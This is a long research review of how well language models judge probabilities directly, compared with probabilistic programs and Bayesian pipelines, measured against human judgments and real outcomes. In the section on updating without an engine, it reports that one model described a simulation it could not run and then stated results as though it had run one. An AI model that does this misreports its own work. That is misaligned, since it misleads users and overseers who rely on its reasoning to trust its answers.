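The designers noticed in individual answers that direct judgment often overreacted to upsets. In one canoe-racing vignette, athlete A's teams repeatedly beat athlete C's team but lose to it once. People still judged C weaker than average. Llama, judging directly with or without chain-of-thought reasoning, rated C particularly strong and predicted that C would now beat A. Kay's program shows how little one upset should count. A win is three times as probable for a strong Kay as for a weak one, so three wins raise the probability that Kay is strong from 0.5 to 0.96. A loss after that lowers it only to 0.89.

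The programs didn't reproduce the narrow peaks in people's clicks. Their distributions were smoother and more uncertain. Direct judgment did produce narrow peaks, but more often in the wrong place. Some of this may be an artefact, since Llama, like the participants, gave only five answers to each question, while each program returned hundreds of samples.

The designers suggest two reasons why the programs fit human judgments better than direct answers did. A program's answers are consistent with each other by construction, and people's answers may be fairly consistent too. Writing a program may also make the language model rely on causes instead of wording. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

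### What else could explain the gap

Llama may also have done better with programs partly because people had shown it how similar stories work. Every prompt in the program pipeline contained worked examples from other sports, with variables, dependencies and code. In the third experiment, Llama also had the helper functions for the order of events. The prompts for direct judgment, as the designers describe them, contained the participants' instructions, the vignette and guidance on how to answer. A fairer test of what running the program adds would give the chain-of-thought version the same examples, with the causal structure explained in words.

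The third experiment is also small. Its nine vignettes, with eight questions each, give 72 average answers, which aren't independent because each vignette's questions concern the same few athletes. The selection of comments may also have favoured programs. An event that happens to one athlete is easy to write as a function that takes the athlete's name as its argument. The researchers left out general comments, such as that it was raining, which might affect each athlete differently.

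Human answers were noisy, so the range of agreement between the two halves of the participants was wide. Matching people as closely as they match each other is easier when they don't agree closely. The researchers dropped a fourth sport, synchronised diving, because participants seemed confused by it and gave widely varying answers.

Finally, the comparison did not include a reasoning model. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024. The designers expected leading reasoning models to be better at both direct judgment and writing programs, but left open which improvement would be larger. An abstract for a later presentation of the Model Olympics work repeats that the architecture beats "the base LM alone", which is a narrower claim than saying that programs beat direct judgment in general.

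### Reasoning models and middling probabilities

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models' direct answers with people's judgments. Its dataset, ProbCOPA, has 210 simple inferences based on 105 premises adapted from an older test of commonsense reasoning. The conclusions are possible but not certain when, for example, the premise is that a drought occurred in the region. One item asks how likely it is that the crops perished as a result, and another asks how likely it is that the water became contaminated.

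Between 25 and 30 people rated each item from 0 to 100. The average ratings were stable. When new participants rated 30 of the items, their averages had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original ones. People used the whole scale, with clusters at the bottom, middle and top and many ratings in between. The ratings for each item gathered around a single peak, so people weren't splitting into groups that read the sentence differently. They agreed most about very likely and very unlikely conclusions, and never closely agreed that a conclusion had a middling probability.

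The researchers then asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 30 ratings of each item. The models came close to people on the very likely and very unlikely items. But they rarely gave middling ratings, so they diverged from people on the items that people found uncertain. GPT-5 gave middling ratings more often than the other models, but still seldom.

The models' ratings also varied less than people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on all 210 items. Raising the temperature didn't fix this, because the models often began to produce random text before their ratings became as varied as people's. Asking them to answer as different personas had little effect. More reasoning effort didn't significantly change the median rating on any of the 30 items tested. Pooling all the models' ratings brought them closer to people's, but a second group of people came closer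 still.

The lack of variety is the less worrying of these two findings. Thirty ratings from one model are more like thirty ratings from one person than like the ratings of thirty people, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to vary as much as a crowd's. Avoiding the middle of the scale is more worrying because it makes the models' typical rating differ from people's. An overseer who read 85 where most people would say 55 would get the wrong impression of what people think.

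Kamath and colleagues tested only direct judgment, so their results don't show that programs would do better. A program might add little on items this short. For the question about the crops, a language model could write `flip(0.85)`, and the inference engine would just return the 0.85 that the model made up. Programs have more to add when several pieces of evidence bear on the same hidden cause, as in the Model Olympics. But they may not restore the missing variety, since the synthesised programs in that study also varied less than people.

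### Training a model on the programs' answers

Even if programs fit human judgments better than direct answers do, a system need not run a program for every uncertain question. Zhang and colleagues used their pipeline, described earlier, to write stories and Pyro programs in bulk, then trained two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, on the programs' answers. They call this method Program-based Posterior Training. The trained models answer questions directly, without running a program.

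The training target is the whole posterior, not just its average. The researchers put each answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and divided the scale into bins, one for each whole number. If the program gives bin k a probability of pₖ and the language model gives the matching number a probability of qₖ, training reduces

loss = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

This loss is lowest when the two distributions are identical. A model that puts nearly all its probability on 70 therefore has a high loss if the program spreads its probability between 50 and 90, even if the program's average is 70.

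On sports stories with human answers, the overall R-squared with people was:

| System | R-squared |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 0.509 |
| Programs from the Model Synthesis Architecture | 0.769 |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 0.775 |

The trained model and the programs fit human judgments about equally well. This weakens the case for running a program at answer time, at least if the goal is to match people. A small neural network can apparently learn to produce similar answers without one, and much faster than an engine that discards thousands of simulated matches. The result also counts against the idea that people's answers fit the programs only because both come from step-by-step inference over an explicit model, since the trained network fits people just as well with no guarantee of consistency.

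The programs were still essential, because they supplied the training data. The test stories had the same sports, form and types of question as the training stories, although the researchers held back some patterns of results, such as a player who wins every match but one, so that the model couldn't simply reuse a memorised answer. A program can be written for a question unlike any in the training set, but it is less clear how the trained model would handle one. The trained model also returns only a number, which leaves an overseer no code to inspect.

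One small test checked whether the trained model behaves as if it had a consistent picture of a story. The test used eight versions of one story, changing a result or swapping two players each time to strengthen the evidence for a player named Jamal. Both the trained and untrained models rated Jamal higher as the evidence improved. The untrained model's ratings levelled off near the end, while the trained model's kept rising by 1 to 2 points at each step and stayed closer to the program's.

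### Errors measured against the program

Zhang and colleagues also report how far each model's answers were from the programs' answers. Training greatly reduced this gap, even on healthcare stories for a model trained only on sports. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, had a wider gap than even the untrained Llama 3 8B.

These scores are much weaker evidence than the comparison with people, because they count the program's output as correct. The trained model learned from programs written by the same pipeline, so it may have learned the pipeline's habits as well as good reasoning, an opportunity Gemini did not have. For example, if the programs tend to build in the assumption that strong athletes try harder, a model that has picked up this assumption will outscore a more realistic one.

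The result for Gemini may also have a simple statistical cause. For Llama, the researchers averaged every number from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the model gave it, which pulls an unsure model's answer towards the middle. They couldn't do this with Gemini, so they used either its single most probable answer or the average of 100 sampled answers. Programs often return cautious answers, which are seldom far off.

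Sometimes the program's answer, which the scoring treats as correct, is plainly wrong. In one story about pickleball, Tariq and Leo win their first match comfortably in calm, cool weather. They later lose narrowly to Sarah and Maya in a howling wind, in their third doubles match of the day. The program gives a probability of 0 that Tariq and Leo would comfortably win a rematch the next morning in calm conditions. A sensible reader might say 30 or 40, which the scoring would count as an error of 30 or 40 points. The zero may come from a confusion of scales, because in most of the dataset's questions about new matches a low number means that the first team wins. Nobody corrected this answer, which is one of almost 60,000 in the dataset.

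Public benchmarks avoid this problem because their answers don't come from the programs. The table shows Llama 3 8B's calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, on five multiple-choice benchmarks. "Rescaled" means the researchers also applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's answers on a dataset more or less confident by the same factor.

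| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, rescaled | Trained | Trained, rescaled | Accuracy, before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.069 | 60.0% / 61.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.462 | 0.245 | 0.275 | 0.223 | 42.2% / 43.2% |
| HellaSwag | 0.196 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.032 | 63.6% / 66.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.158 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.051 | 78.6% / 79.6% |
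| Winogrande | 0.289 | 0.126 | 0.094 | 0.080 | 54.5% / 58.1% |

Training on invented sports, clinics and workshops made the model much less overconfident about unrelated questions. Simple rescaling of the confidence scores achieved most of this improvement, and did better on HellaSwag. But rescaling needs a separate adjustment for each dataset, while the trained model's confidence was better even before any rescaling. Combining the two methods usually worked best. Accuracy rose only slightly. On OpenEstimate, the set of statistical questions discussed earlier, the average error fell from 29.0 to 23.3.

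The benefit seems to come from the spread of the posterior. Training the same model on only the average of each posterior reduced its calibration error on MMLU to 0.216, compared with 0.112 for training on the full distribution. So the programs are useful for training a model to estimate uncertainty, even though some of the programs' individual answers are wrong.

### Inferring what someone wants

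Most other comparisons with human judgment concern social reasoning, where an observer infers what someone wants or believes from what they do. The usual approach is inverse planning, which works backwards from actions to goals, as in the earlier example of people walking or cycling to lunch.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, applied this to stories about a game show. In one, Alice can go for a gold trophy 2 steps to the east, a silver one 3 steps to the south or a bronze one 5 steps to the south, and she walks 4 steps south. The program's prior makes each trophy's appeal proportional to 1 divided by its distance, which gives gold a probability of 48%, silver 32% and bronze 19%. A player who wanted silver would have stopped after three steps, so the fourth step counts heavily against silver, and the program gives bronze the highest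 probability. People also favoured bronze, while GPT-4 favoured silver when it answered directly.

GPT-3.5 only translated the English into code, and people had designed the rest of the model. Across 18 stories with 46 participants, the correlations with people's ratings were 0.927 for the program, 0.658 for GPT-4 answering directly and 0.100 for GPT-3.5 answering directly. (The R-squared values for the first two are 0.86 and 0.43.) GPT-4 did well on simple stories, but its ratings had almost no correlation with people's when an odd rule applied, such as that a key opens only doors of a different colour. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped GPT-4 follow the rule, but it answered without any.

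*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) describes a successor, LIRAS, which also writes the model of the situation. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the instructions and pictures of a simple grid, then writes code for the rules, the layout and what the person might want or believe. An inference engine does the rest. The researchers compared LIRAS with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They also tested what the engine contributes by having Gemini write the same kind of code and then state the answers itself. These are the correlations with people's judgments:

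| Task | LIRAS | Code but no engine | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food trucks: what a student believes | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: what a student wants | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: effort of crossing terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Maze: one key per door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Maze: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
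| Maze: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Maze: key and door differ in colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Maze: two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The middle column isolates the engine's contribution, which the Model Olympics experiments didn't do. A written model of the situation was little help to Gemini 2.0 Flash when it had to work out the probabilities itself. But Gemini 2.0 Flash is a small, fast model, and the researchers didn't run the same comparison with o3.

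LIRAS matched human judgments clearly better than o3 on the food trucks and the value of packages. On the mazes, o3 did about as well as LIRAS except with reusable keys. Across all nine tasks, o3 was slightly ahead on three, by margins well within the uncertainty. In one maze with reusable keys, people and LIRAS rated two gems as about equally likely to be the player's goal, because a single key could open both doors on the way to one of them. The other models generally favored the gem that would have been most likely under the ordinary rule.

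o3 is an old model by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4 was far behind the program in 2023, but o3 was level on several tasks two years later, so newer models may well have closed more of the gap. LIRAS would also improve with a better language model inside it, because its errors were mostly in reading the pictures and writing valid code. The researchers had to check and resample the code repeatedly.

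Other systems let the program change during inference. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model of a person's mind, infers an answer and then adjusts the model, for instance by changing which mental variables it contains or which moments in the story it considers. The LIRAS researchers tried *AutoToM* on their tasks, but it accepts only text, and neither of the two models they used to turn the pictures into text was accurate enough.

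The closest fits come from a model whose structure people wrote. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, studied what observers conclude when, say, two people take bites from the same burrito. In their model, people weigh how much they want the food against physical effort and social discomfort, where

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

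Risk is how much an action exposes people to each other, and γ controls how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. With γ = 1, sharing a burrito is nine times as uncomfortable for two people with an intimacy of 0.1 as for two with an intimacy of 0.9. Taking bites from the same burrito is therefore evidence of a close relationship. The evidence is weaker if the pair were starving or had no knife, which is another case of explaining away.

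A language model listed what else the pair could have done and scored each action for risk, effort and how well it satisfied their desire. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the predictions of Chen and colleagues' model correlated with people's average changes of opinion at about 0.99. They fitted the model's weights to human answers, which improves the match, but always tested it on stories left out of the fitting. With weights fitted to the food stories, the model also predicted answers about sleeping arrangements, secrets and shared towels, with a correlation of 0.977. They compared the model with two simpler versions, one without discomfort and one with only discomfort. The experiments are strong evidence that people take relationships into account in this way, but they don't show how well a language model would do by answering directly.

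### Programs or patterns

A good fit doesn't show that people have anything like a program in their heads. In Program-based Posterior Training, a network that runs no program fits people equally well. Studdiford and Lupyan propose instead that people reason about everyday events mostly by matching patterns. On this view, the words "stove" and "soup" suggest warming, often strongly enough to outweigh the fact that the soup is on the table.

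Their evidence is that irrelevant content changes people's answers. People were better at reasoning about compass directions when the landmark was a distant city (64% correct) than when it was a nearby painting (58%), although the geometry was the same. People in a second group often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same item again, so the errors weren't just lapses of attention. Across categories of question, the accuracy of Gemma 4 12B had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. When the researchers disturbed neurons inside language models, the neurons that responded to specific content mattered more for the models' resemblance to people than those that responded to abstract structure.

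A defender of programs can reply that people sometimes build the wrong model. Someone who overlooks where the soup is will reason correctly from a mistaken program and conclude that the soup gets warmer. That is plausible for this item, but one could explain away almost any error like this. To test the reply, researchers would need independent evidence of which model a person had built, such as what they remember about the story afterwards. The neuron experiments aren't decisive either, because they concern language models, and two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

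The two theories may also be less opposed than they sound. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) reports that step-by-step probabilistic reasoning over a mixture of ordinary language and code best explains people's behaviour across several learning tasks. In the Model Synthesis Architecture, too, a pattern-matching network chooses the variables before any inference begins. The third Model Olympics experiment suggests that explicit inference helps most when a story contains a detail that changes how the other evidence should count. Studdiford and Lupyan's items involve a single step, so they call for less explicit inference.

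## Accuracy and calibration on everyday decisions and estimates

People can be wrong too, so a system also needs to be tested against the facts. Three properties matter here. Accuracy is how close the system's probabilities are to the truth. Calibration is how well they match the frequency of events, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Coherence is whether the probabilities are consistent with each other, for example whether those of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

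Exact inference in a probabilistic program guarantees only coherence, as two lines can show:

```
var rainInCairo = function() { return flip(0.95) }
Infer({method: 'enumerate', model: rainInCairo})
```

For a July day in Cairo, this program returns 0.95 for rain and 0.05 for no rain. The probabilities are coherent because they add up to 1, but they are inaccurate because it almost never rains there in July.

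The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On a dry day, the Cairo program scores 0.90.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If it rains in a town on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, but can't tell a wet day from a dry one. Someone who says 80% before every wet day and 20% before every dry day gets a better score, 0.04, despite being badly calibrated, since rain follows the 80% forecasts every time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cautions that a low Brier score doesn't by itself establish how much a model knows about individual questions. If only 5% of the events in a test happen, saying 5% each time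 scores about 0.05.

Overconfidence can also make a model's probabilities poor even when most of its guesses are right. In *CHAIN* (2026), a language model that answered directly was right 61% of the time, but its Brier score was 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A system that reasoned over a graph of causes and times was right 69% of the time and scored 0.202. Calibration can also improve with little change in accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues found when they trained models on the answers of probabilistic programs.

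More coherent models tend to be more accurate. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by the guaranteed profit a gambler could make by betting against a model's stated probabilities. Across 15 models that forecast stocks one day ahead, this profit varied about a hundredfold, and the models' rankings by coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Better models may also be better at both coherence and accuracy, so this is weak evidence that making a particular model coherent would make it more accurate.

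### What counts as the truth

The most direct way to test forecasts is to compare them with what later happened. A single yes-or-no outcome can't show whether 60% or 80% was the better forecast, so researchers need hundreds of questions. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, which is a good reason to compare systems on the same questions. A model tested on past events may also find the answer online. Murphy's system filtered its search results several times, but an audit still flagged information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the results it kept. Most everyday questions can't be tested this way because their outcomes aren't recorded.

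Survey frequencies, as used in OpenEstimate, provide actual probabilities to compare estimates with. They suit questions such as the typical age of widows in California. However, a frequency describes a group, not the particular widow in a story, and survey data include any mistakes people make when reporting about themselves.

The third option is to ask people which of two facts is better evidence for a conclusion, and to treat the majority's preference as the truth. This works for almost any story, but the majority can be wrong. The test also checks only the order of the probabilities, so it can't measure calibration. If people think the first fact is stronger evidence, a system that answers 0.52 and 0.51 does as well as one that answers 0.95 and 0.60.

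### A small model for each question

Some simpler relatives of program pipelines ask a language model for variables and probabilities and leave the rest to a calculation. Xia, Lu and Eisner (2024), in *Let's Think Var-by-Var*, tried this on questions such as what an Airbnb with at least two beds costs in Newark, New Jersey. Their system has four steps:

1. The language model lists up to four relevant variables, for instance price, number of beds, location and rating.
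2. It chooses pairs of variables that affect each other.
3. It answers a separate question about the distribution of each variable, and about how one variable in each pair depends on the other.
4. An optimiser finds a single distribution that fits these answers as well as possible.

The last step is necessary because the answers can conflict. Suppose the language model states that half of all listings cost over $150, that 40% are entire homes, and that 70% of homes and 20% of other listings cost over $150. The last three numbers imply that only 40% of listings cost over $150 (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). The optimiser looks for a compromise by minimising

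−H(p) + c × Σᵢ (bᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here bᵢ is a probability that the language model stated, pᵢ is the same probability under the fitted distribution p, and c sets the penalty for a mismatch between the two. H is entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more spread out. The entropy term keeps the fitted distribution from being more definite than the stated probabilities require, so statisticians call this a maximum-entropy method.

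Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and compared the results with real listings and surveys. For the baseline, the same model answered directly after chain-of-thought reasoning, and they averaged many such answers so that both methods made a similar number of calls. The table gives the total variation distance, the share of probability that one would have to move to turn the answer into the true distribution:

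| Questions about | Direct judgment | Fitted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How Americans spend their time | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| Airbnb listings | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| People's values in six countries | 0.166 | 0.163 |

The fitted model was no better overall. One reason is that step 3 also includes the original question, so the optimiser fits the model partly to the direct answer. Xia and colleagues suggest that the questions were also too easy. The method can help only when the language model can't give the right answer directly but can give other facts that together imply it.

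They also altered the models to see what affected the error. Swapping up to two variables for random ones made no significant difference, while replacing the stated probabilities with the true ones brought the error towards zero. On these questions, the language model's choice of variables seems to have mattered much less than how accurate its probabilities were.

### Adding up the factors for and against

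Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, built a system for choosing between two outcomes, such as whether or not to put a charging station at a certain place. It works like this:

1. The language model describes situations that would favour each outcome and condenses them into factors, each with a few possible values.
2. It judges which outcome each value favours. A value starts with a probability of 75% for the outcome it favours.
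3. It rates 128 random combinations of values in words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". An optimiser adjusts the probabilities of the individual values to match these ratings.
4. Given a new fact, the language model decides which values the fact implies. BIRD treats the possible values of every other factor as equally likely and computes the answer.

BIRD combines the factors by multiplying their odds. If two values each favour a station with 75% probability, each has odds of 3 to 1, and the combined odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. This is right only if the two values are independent evidence. Multiplying the odds for "on a busy highway" and "heavy traffic" would probably count the same advantage twice.

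The main test used 350 pairs of facts from a commonsense dataset. Both facts in a pair supported the same outcome, and crowd workers judged which one supported it more strongly, or whether they were equal. Each system had to estimate the outcome's probability from each fact separately. The score is F1, which here is roughly the share of pairs a system gets right, and random guessing scores 0.33. BIRD scored 0.59 with both Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. When asked for probabilities directly, the same models scored at most 0.31, and GPT-4 scored 0.29.

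GPT-4 did worse than chance when it gave each fact a separate probability, but scored 0.54 when it was shown both facts and asked to pick the stronger one. It could often identify the stronger fact, but its separate probabilities didn't reflect the difference. A model that uses only a few round numbers will often give both facts the same probability, while BIRD's calculation produces finer differences.

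BIRD's advantage was much smaller when the task was only to choose the more likely outcome. With Llama 3.1, it beat a majority vote over chain-of-thought answers by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points on three datasets. With Llama 2, it beat the vote by 2.4 points on one dataset but trailed it by 2.8 and 4.8 points on the other two. Feng and colleagues left out every case in which the new fact matched none of BIRD's factors.

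Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) designed *ANCHOR* to fix both the missing matches and the double counting. ANCHOR generates factors over several rounds, sorts them into themes and searches the themes for factors that fit the new fact. It then computes two answers and takes a weighted average of them. The first answer treats all the factors as separate evidence. For the second, the language model groups related factors under a hidden variable, so that several signs of the same thing count for less.

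On an expanded version of the same dataset, with every method using Qwen2.5 72B, ANCHOR scored 0.606 and the best form of direct judgment scored 0.470. BIRD scored 0.526 when it had to match every fact to at least one factor. Under its original rule, it found no match for 12% of the facts and scored 0.421, below direct judgment. BIRD's large lead in 2024 therefore came partly from weak baselines and from leaving out the unmatched cases.

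Removing the answer with hidden variables lowered ANCHOR's score by 0.09 with the 72B model, but by only 0.014 with a 32B model. A larger language model could also make up for the lack of a network on some tasks. DeepSeek-V3, deciding directly after chain-of-thought reasoning, was right 85% of the time on a planning dataset, versus 76% for ANCHOR with Qwen2.5 72B. ANCHOR scored slightly higher on a harder dataset about the order of events, 82% to 80%.

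These results are mainly of historical interest, because Llama 2, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 all date from 2024 or earlier and far stronger models now exist.

### What a list of factors can't express

These three systems mostly build small networks with a fixed form. Such networks lack a full program's reusable functions, so they can't easily carry Kay's strength or an injury over from one match to the next.

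BIRD also can't represent explaining away, because each factor value multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. If Kay loses, Kay's slackness is an excuse and should raise the odds that Kay is strong. Before the match, it should have no effect on those odds, but BIRD would have to raise them by the same amount. Feng and colleagues didn't test for this kind of interaction, so a good score on their tests doesn't show that a list of factors is enough for a story like Kay's.

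### The same evidence, with and without Bayes' rule

Newer studies compare direct judgment with an explicit Bayesian calculation on real forecasting questions. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected evidence for each question. In the direct version, a language model read all of it and gave a forecast. In the LEAP version, the model saw one item at a time and rated how strongly that item supported each possible answer. Ordinary code then turned these ratings into likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule, starting from a prior based on past data or on the model's background knowledge.

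LEAP raised the share of correct answers by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points for all five models tested, which included GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Its Brier scores were clearly better for three models and about the same or slightly worse for the other two. On a smaller set of questions, it cut calibration error from 0.184 to 0.088. It helped more on questions about the more distant future, where direct forecasts stayed confident despite weaker evidence.

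Murphy found the opposite. In Murphy's system, a language model searches the web step by step, keeping a written summary of the evidence and a running probability that it revises itself. Murphy then replayed the same evidence but used Bayes' rule to revise the probability. For each search result, a language model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen and, separately, if it weren't. The likelihood ratio was the ratio of the two ratings after adding 0.5 to each.

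On 80 questions, the language model's own revisions had a Brier score of 0.088. The best Bayesian version scored 0.117, not much better than the 0.136 from leaving the starting probabilities unchanged. It scored 0.117 even though Murphy had used the same 80 questions to tune a setting that reduced the weight of the evidence. In the simplest version, the best setting reduced that weight by 95%.

Both studies apply Bayes' rule correctly, so the difference must have another cause. It may come from the question put to the language model. A news article about a candidate may look equally typical whether or not the candidate wins, so a typicality rating could miss much of what the article implies. LEAP asks directly which answer the evidence supports. The baselines also differ, since Murphy's forecaster revised its estimate over many steps, while LEAP's direct version read everything at once. Bayes'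 rule can't correct poor likelihoods, and a good forecaster may do better by judging the evidence as a whole.

### Can language models update without an engine?

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether language models can do the Bayesian calculation themselves. They first tested coherence with 30 sets of related questions. Asked in separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. When each question had its own chat, the answers to most sets contained contradictions. With all the questions in one chat, Gemini's answers were contradictory in only 10% of the sets, and Gemma 4 31B's in one. Putting both questions to the same program would avoid such contradictions, but separately written programs could also contradict each other.

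To test updating, the researchers invented worlds of fictional proteins. The prompt gave a prior and every probability needed to work out which protein a series of measurements came from. In one simple example, the correct posterior for a protein was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 when it had to reply at once and 0.967 when it could reason first. None of the five models tested could update reliably without reasoning, but when the newer ones could reason, they were almost exactly right on the simple worlds, apart from occasional arithmetic errors.

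In harder worlds, no formula gives the answer and a simulation is necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this in its reasoning. When it couldn't run code, however, it described a simulation and then reported results as though it had run one. These are its answers for one example:

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
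| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

An overseer reading the reasoning would have seen the right method followed by numbers that didn't come from a simulation. Gemma 4 31B was an exception, as it detected that it couldn't run code and tried to approximate the answer by hand.

When Gemini could run code, it wrote a short Python program that drew a million random samples for each protein and measured how well they fitted the observations. This program was in effect an inference engine, so Gemini no longer needed an external one.

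Filbry and colleagues also tested models on 20 Questions, in which a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. An existing system, BED-LLM, keeps track of the possible animals outside the language model. It had helped earlier models, but three newer reasoning models did not consistently play better with it than without it.

These tests simplify most of the hard parts of everyday inference or do them for the language model. The protein worlds list every variable and probability, so they show that language models can calculate a posterior, but not that they can build a good model of Kay's match.

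### Parts, arithmetic or extra computation

A system that beats direct judgment may do so because it breaks the question into parts, because software does the arithmetic exactly, or because it uses more computation. Researchers can separate the effects of these three factors by changing one at a time.

Most of BIRD's improvement over direct judgment came from breaking the question into factors. With Llama 3.1, direct judgment scored 0.309 at best and the full system scored 0.588. A crude version that only computed the share of factors in favour of an outcome scored 0.532, achieving about 80% of the gain without any fitted probabilities. A version that gave every factor a fixed probability of 75% or 25% scored 0.568.

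But asking a model to break up a question without writing a program may not help. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports that instructions to split a forecast into separate events or time periods made no significant difference. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning made the Brier score worse by 0.03.

LEAP has the most informative set of comparisons:

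| Method | Tokens per question | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 5,733 | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Direct, with LEAP's prior | 6,521 | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Direct, with the prior, average of two answers | 11,753 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Averaging instead of Bayes' rule | not given | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP, each item rated once | 5,869 | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| LEAP, full version | 11,508 | 0.206 | 0.088 |

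Extra computation can't explain most of LEAP's gain. Tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, are a rough measure of computation. LEAP with single ratings used about as many tokens as the simplest direct forecast but did much better, while doubling the tokens to get a second direct answer barely helped. LEAP did improve when it used extra tokens to rate each item of evidence again.

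How the evidence was combined also mattered. If three independent items each point to an answer with 70% probability, their average is still 70%, but Bayes' rule with an even prior gives 93%. That is too confident if all three quote the same report, so LEAP keeps only one item from each source. Removing this safeguard raised its calibration error from 0.088 to 0.158. Without a sensible prior, its Brier score was 0.281, worse than direct judgment. When Chen and colleagues halved or doubled the strength of all the likelihoods, the Brier score changed by no more than 0.011.

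The value of exact arithmetic depends on the language model. In the LIRAS experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash did far worse without an engine. The protein tests suggest that reasoning models can now handle small calculations like Kay's by themselves. They still need to run code when the answer requires a simulation, as in the tug-of-war and canoe-racing programs.

LEAP's comparison with two direct answers doesn't test longer reasoning, which is also extra computation. A better experiment would have one of the strongest current models answer the same everyday questions in three ways: with unlimited reasoning, with reasoning plus its own written list of factors and probabilities, and with a full probabilistic program. No such comparison seems to exist for the leading models of late 2026. If the written list did as well as the program, running the program would be unnecessary for accuracy, though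 it would still guarantee that the answer follows from the stated assumptions.

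## What can be checked mechanically in a probabilistic program

An answer follows from a program's assumptions only if the code runs, its distributions and observations are legal and correctly used, the whole program defines a proper probability model, and the inference engine computes that model's posterior accurately enough. Software can check much of this without human judgment, though the later checks generally take more computation. None of these checks can establish that the assumptions are true.

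### Does the program run?

Some pipelines check only that a program compiles and runs once, which usually takes seconds. The system in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* accepts the first program that compiles and returns an answer.

The share of programs that pass depends heavily on the problem. These are the results when Domke had Llama 3.3 70B write Stan programs from plain-language descriptions:

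| Problem | Programs written | Share that ran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias of a coin (three versions) | 1,024 each | 83–97% |
| Rain tomorrow | 1,024 | 94% |
| City temperatures | 1,024 | 72% |
| Election polls | 1,024 | 55% |
| Gold in a rod, 30 measurements | 16,384 | 1.2% |
| Gold in a rod, 150 measurements | 16,384 | 0.4% |

The description of the gold problem left out the data types, which probably made it harder to write valid code. Fewer programs ran with 150 measurements than with 30, so a successful run on one dataset doesn't guarantee success on another.

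Whether a program compiles also depends on the language model that wrote it. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) had seven language models each write 200 PyMC programs for a simple problem. The share that compiled ranged from 6% for Mistral 7B to 100% for Qwen3 Coder 30B.

Running a program catches a call to an undefined function if some run reaches the call. If the call is in a branch that executes in 1 run in 10,000, a thousand runs will probably miss it.

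Other errors never stop a program. In the memoised version of Kay's program, `slack` is a function that takes a player and a match. Suppose the language model writes `condition(slack)` instead of `condition(slack('kay', 'match-1'))`. WebPPL follows JavaScript in treating any function as true, so the condition keeps every run. After Kay's loss, the probability that Kay is strong stays at 0.23, although the report that Kay slacked should have raised it to 0.44. Stan checks types before running anything, so a similar mistake would not compile. In WebPPL, an overseer could have software count how many runs each condition rejects, since a condition that rejects none is either redundant or broken.

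### Are the parameters legal and the observations right?

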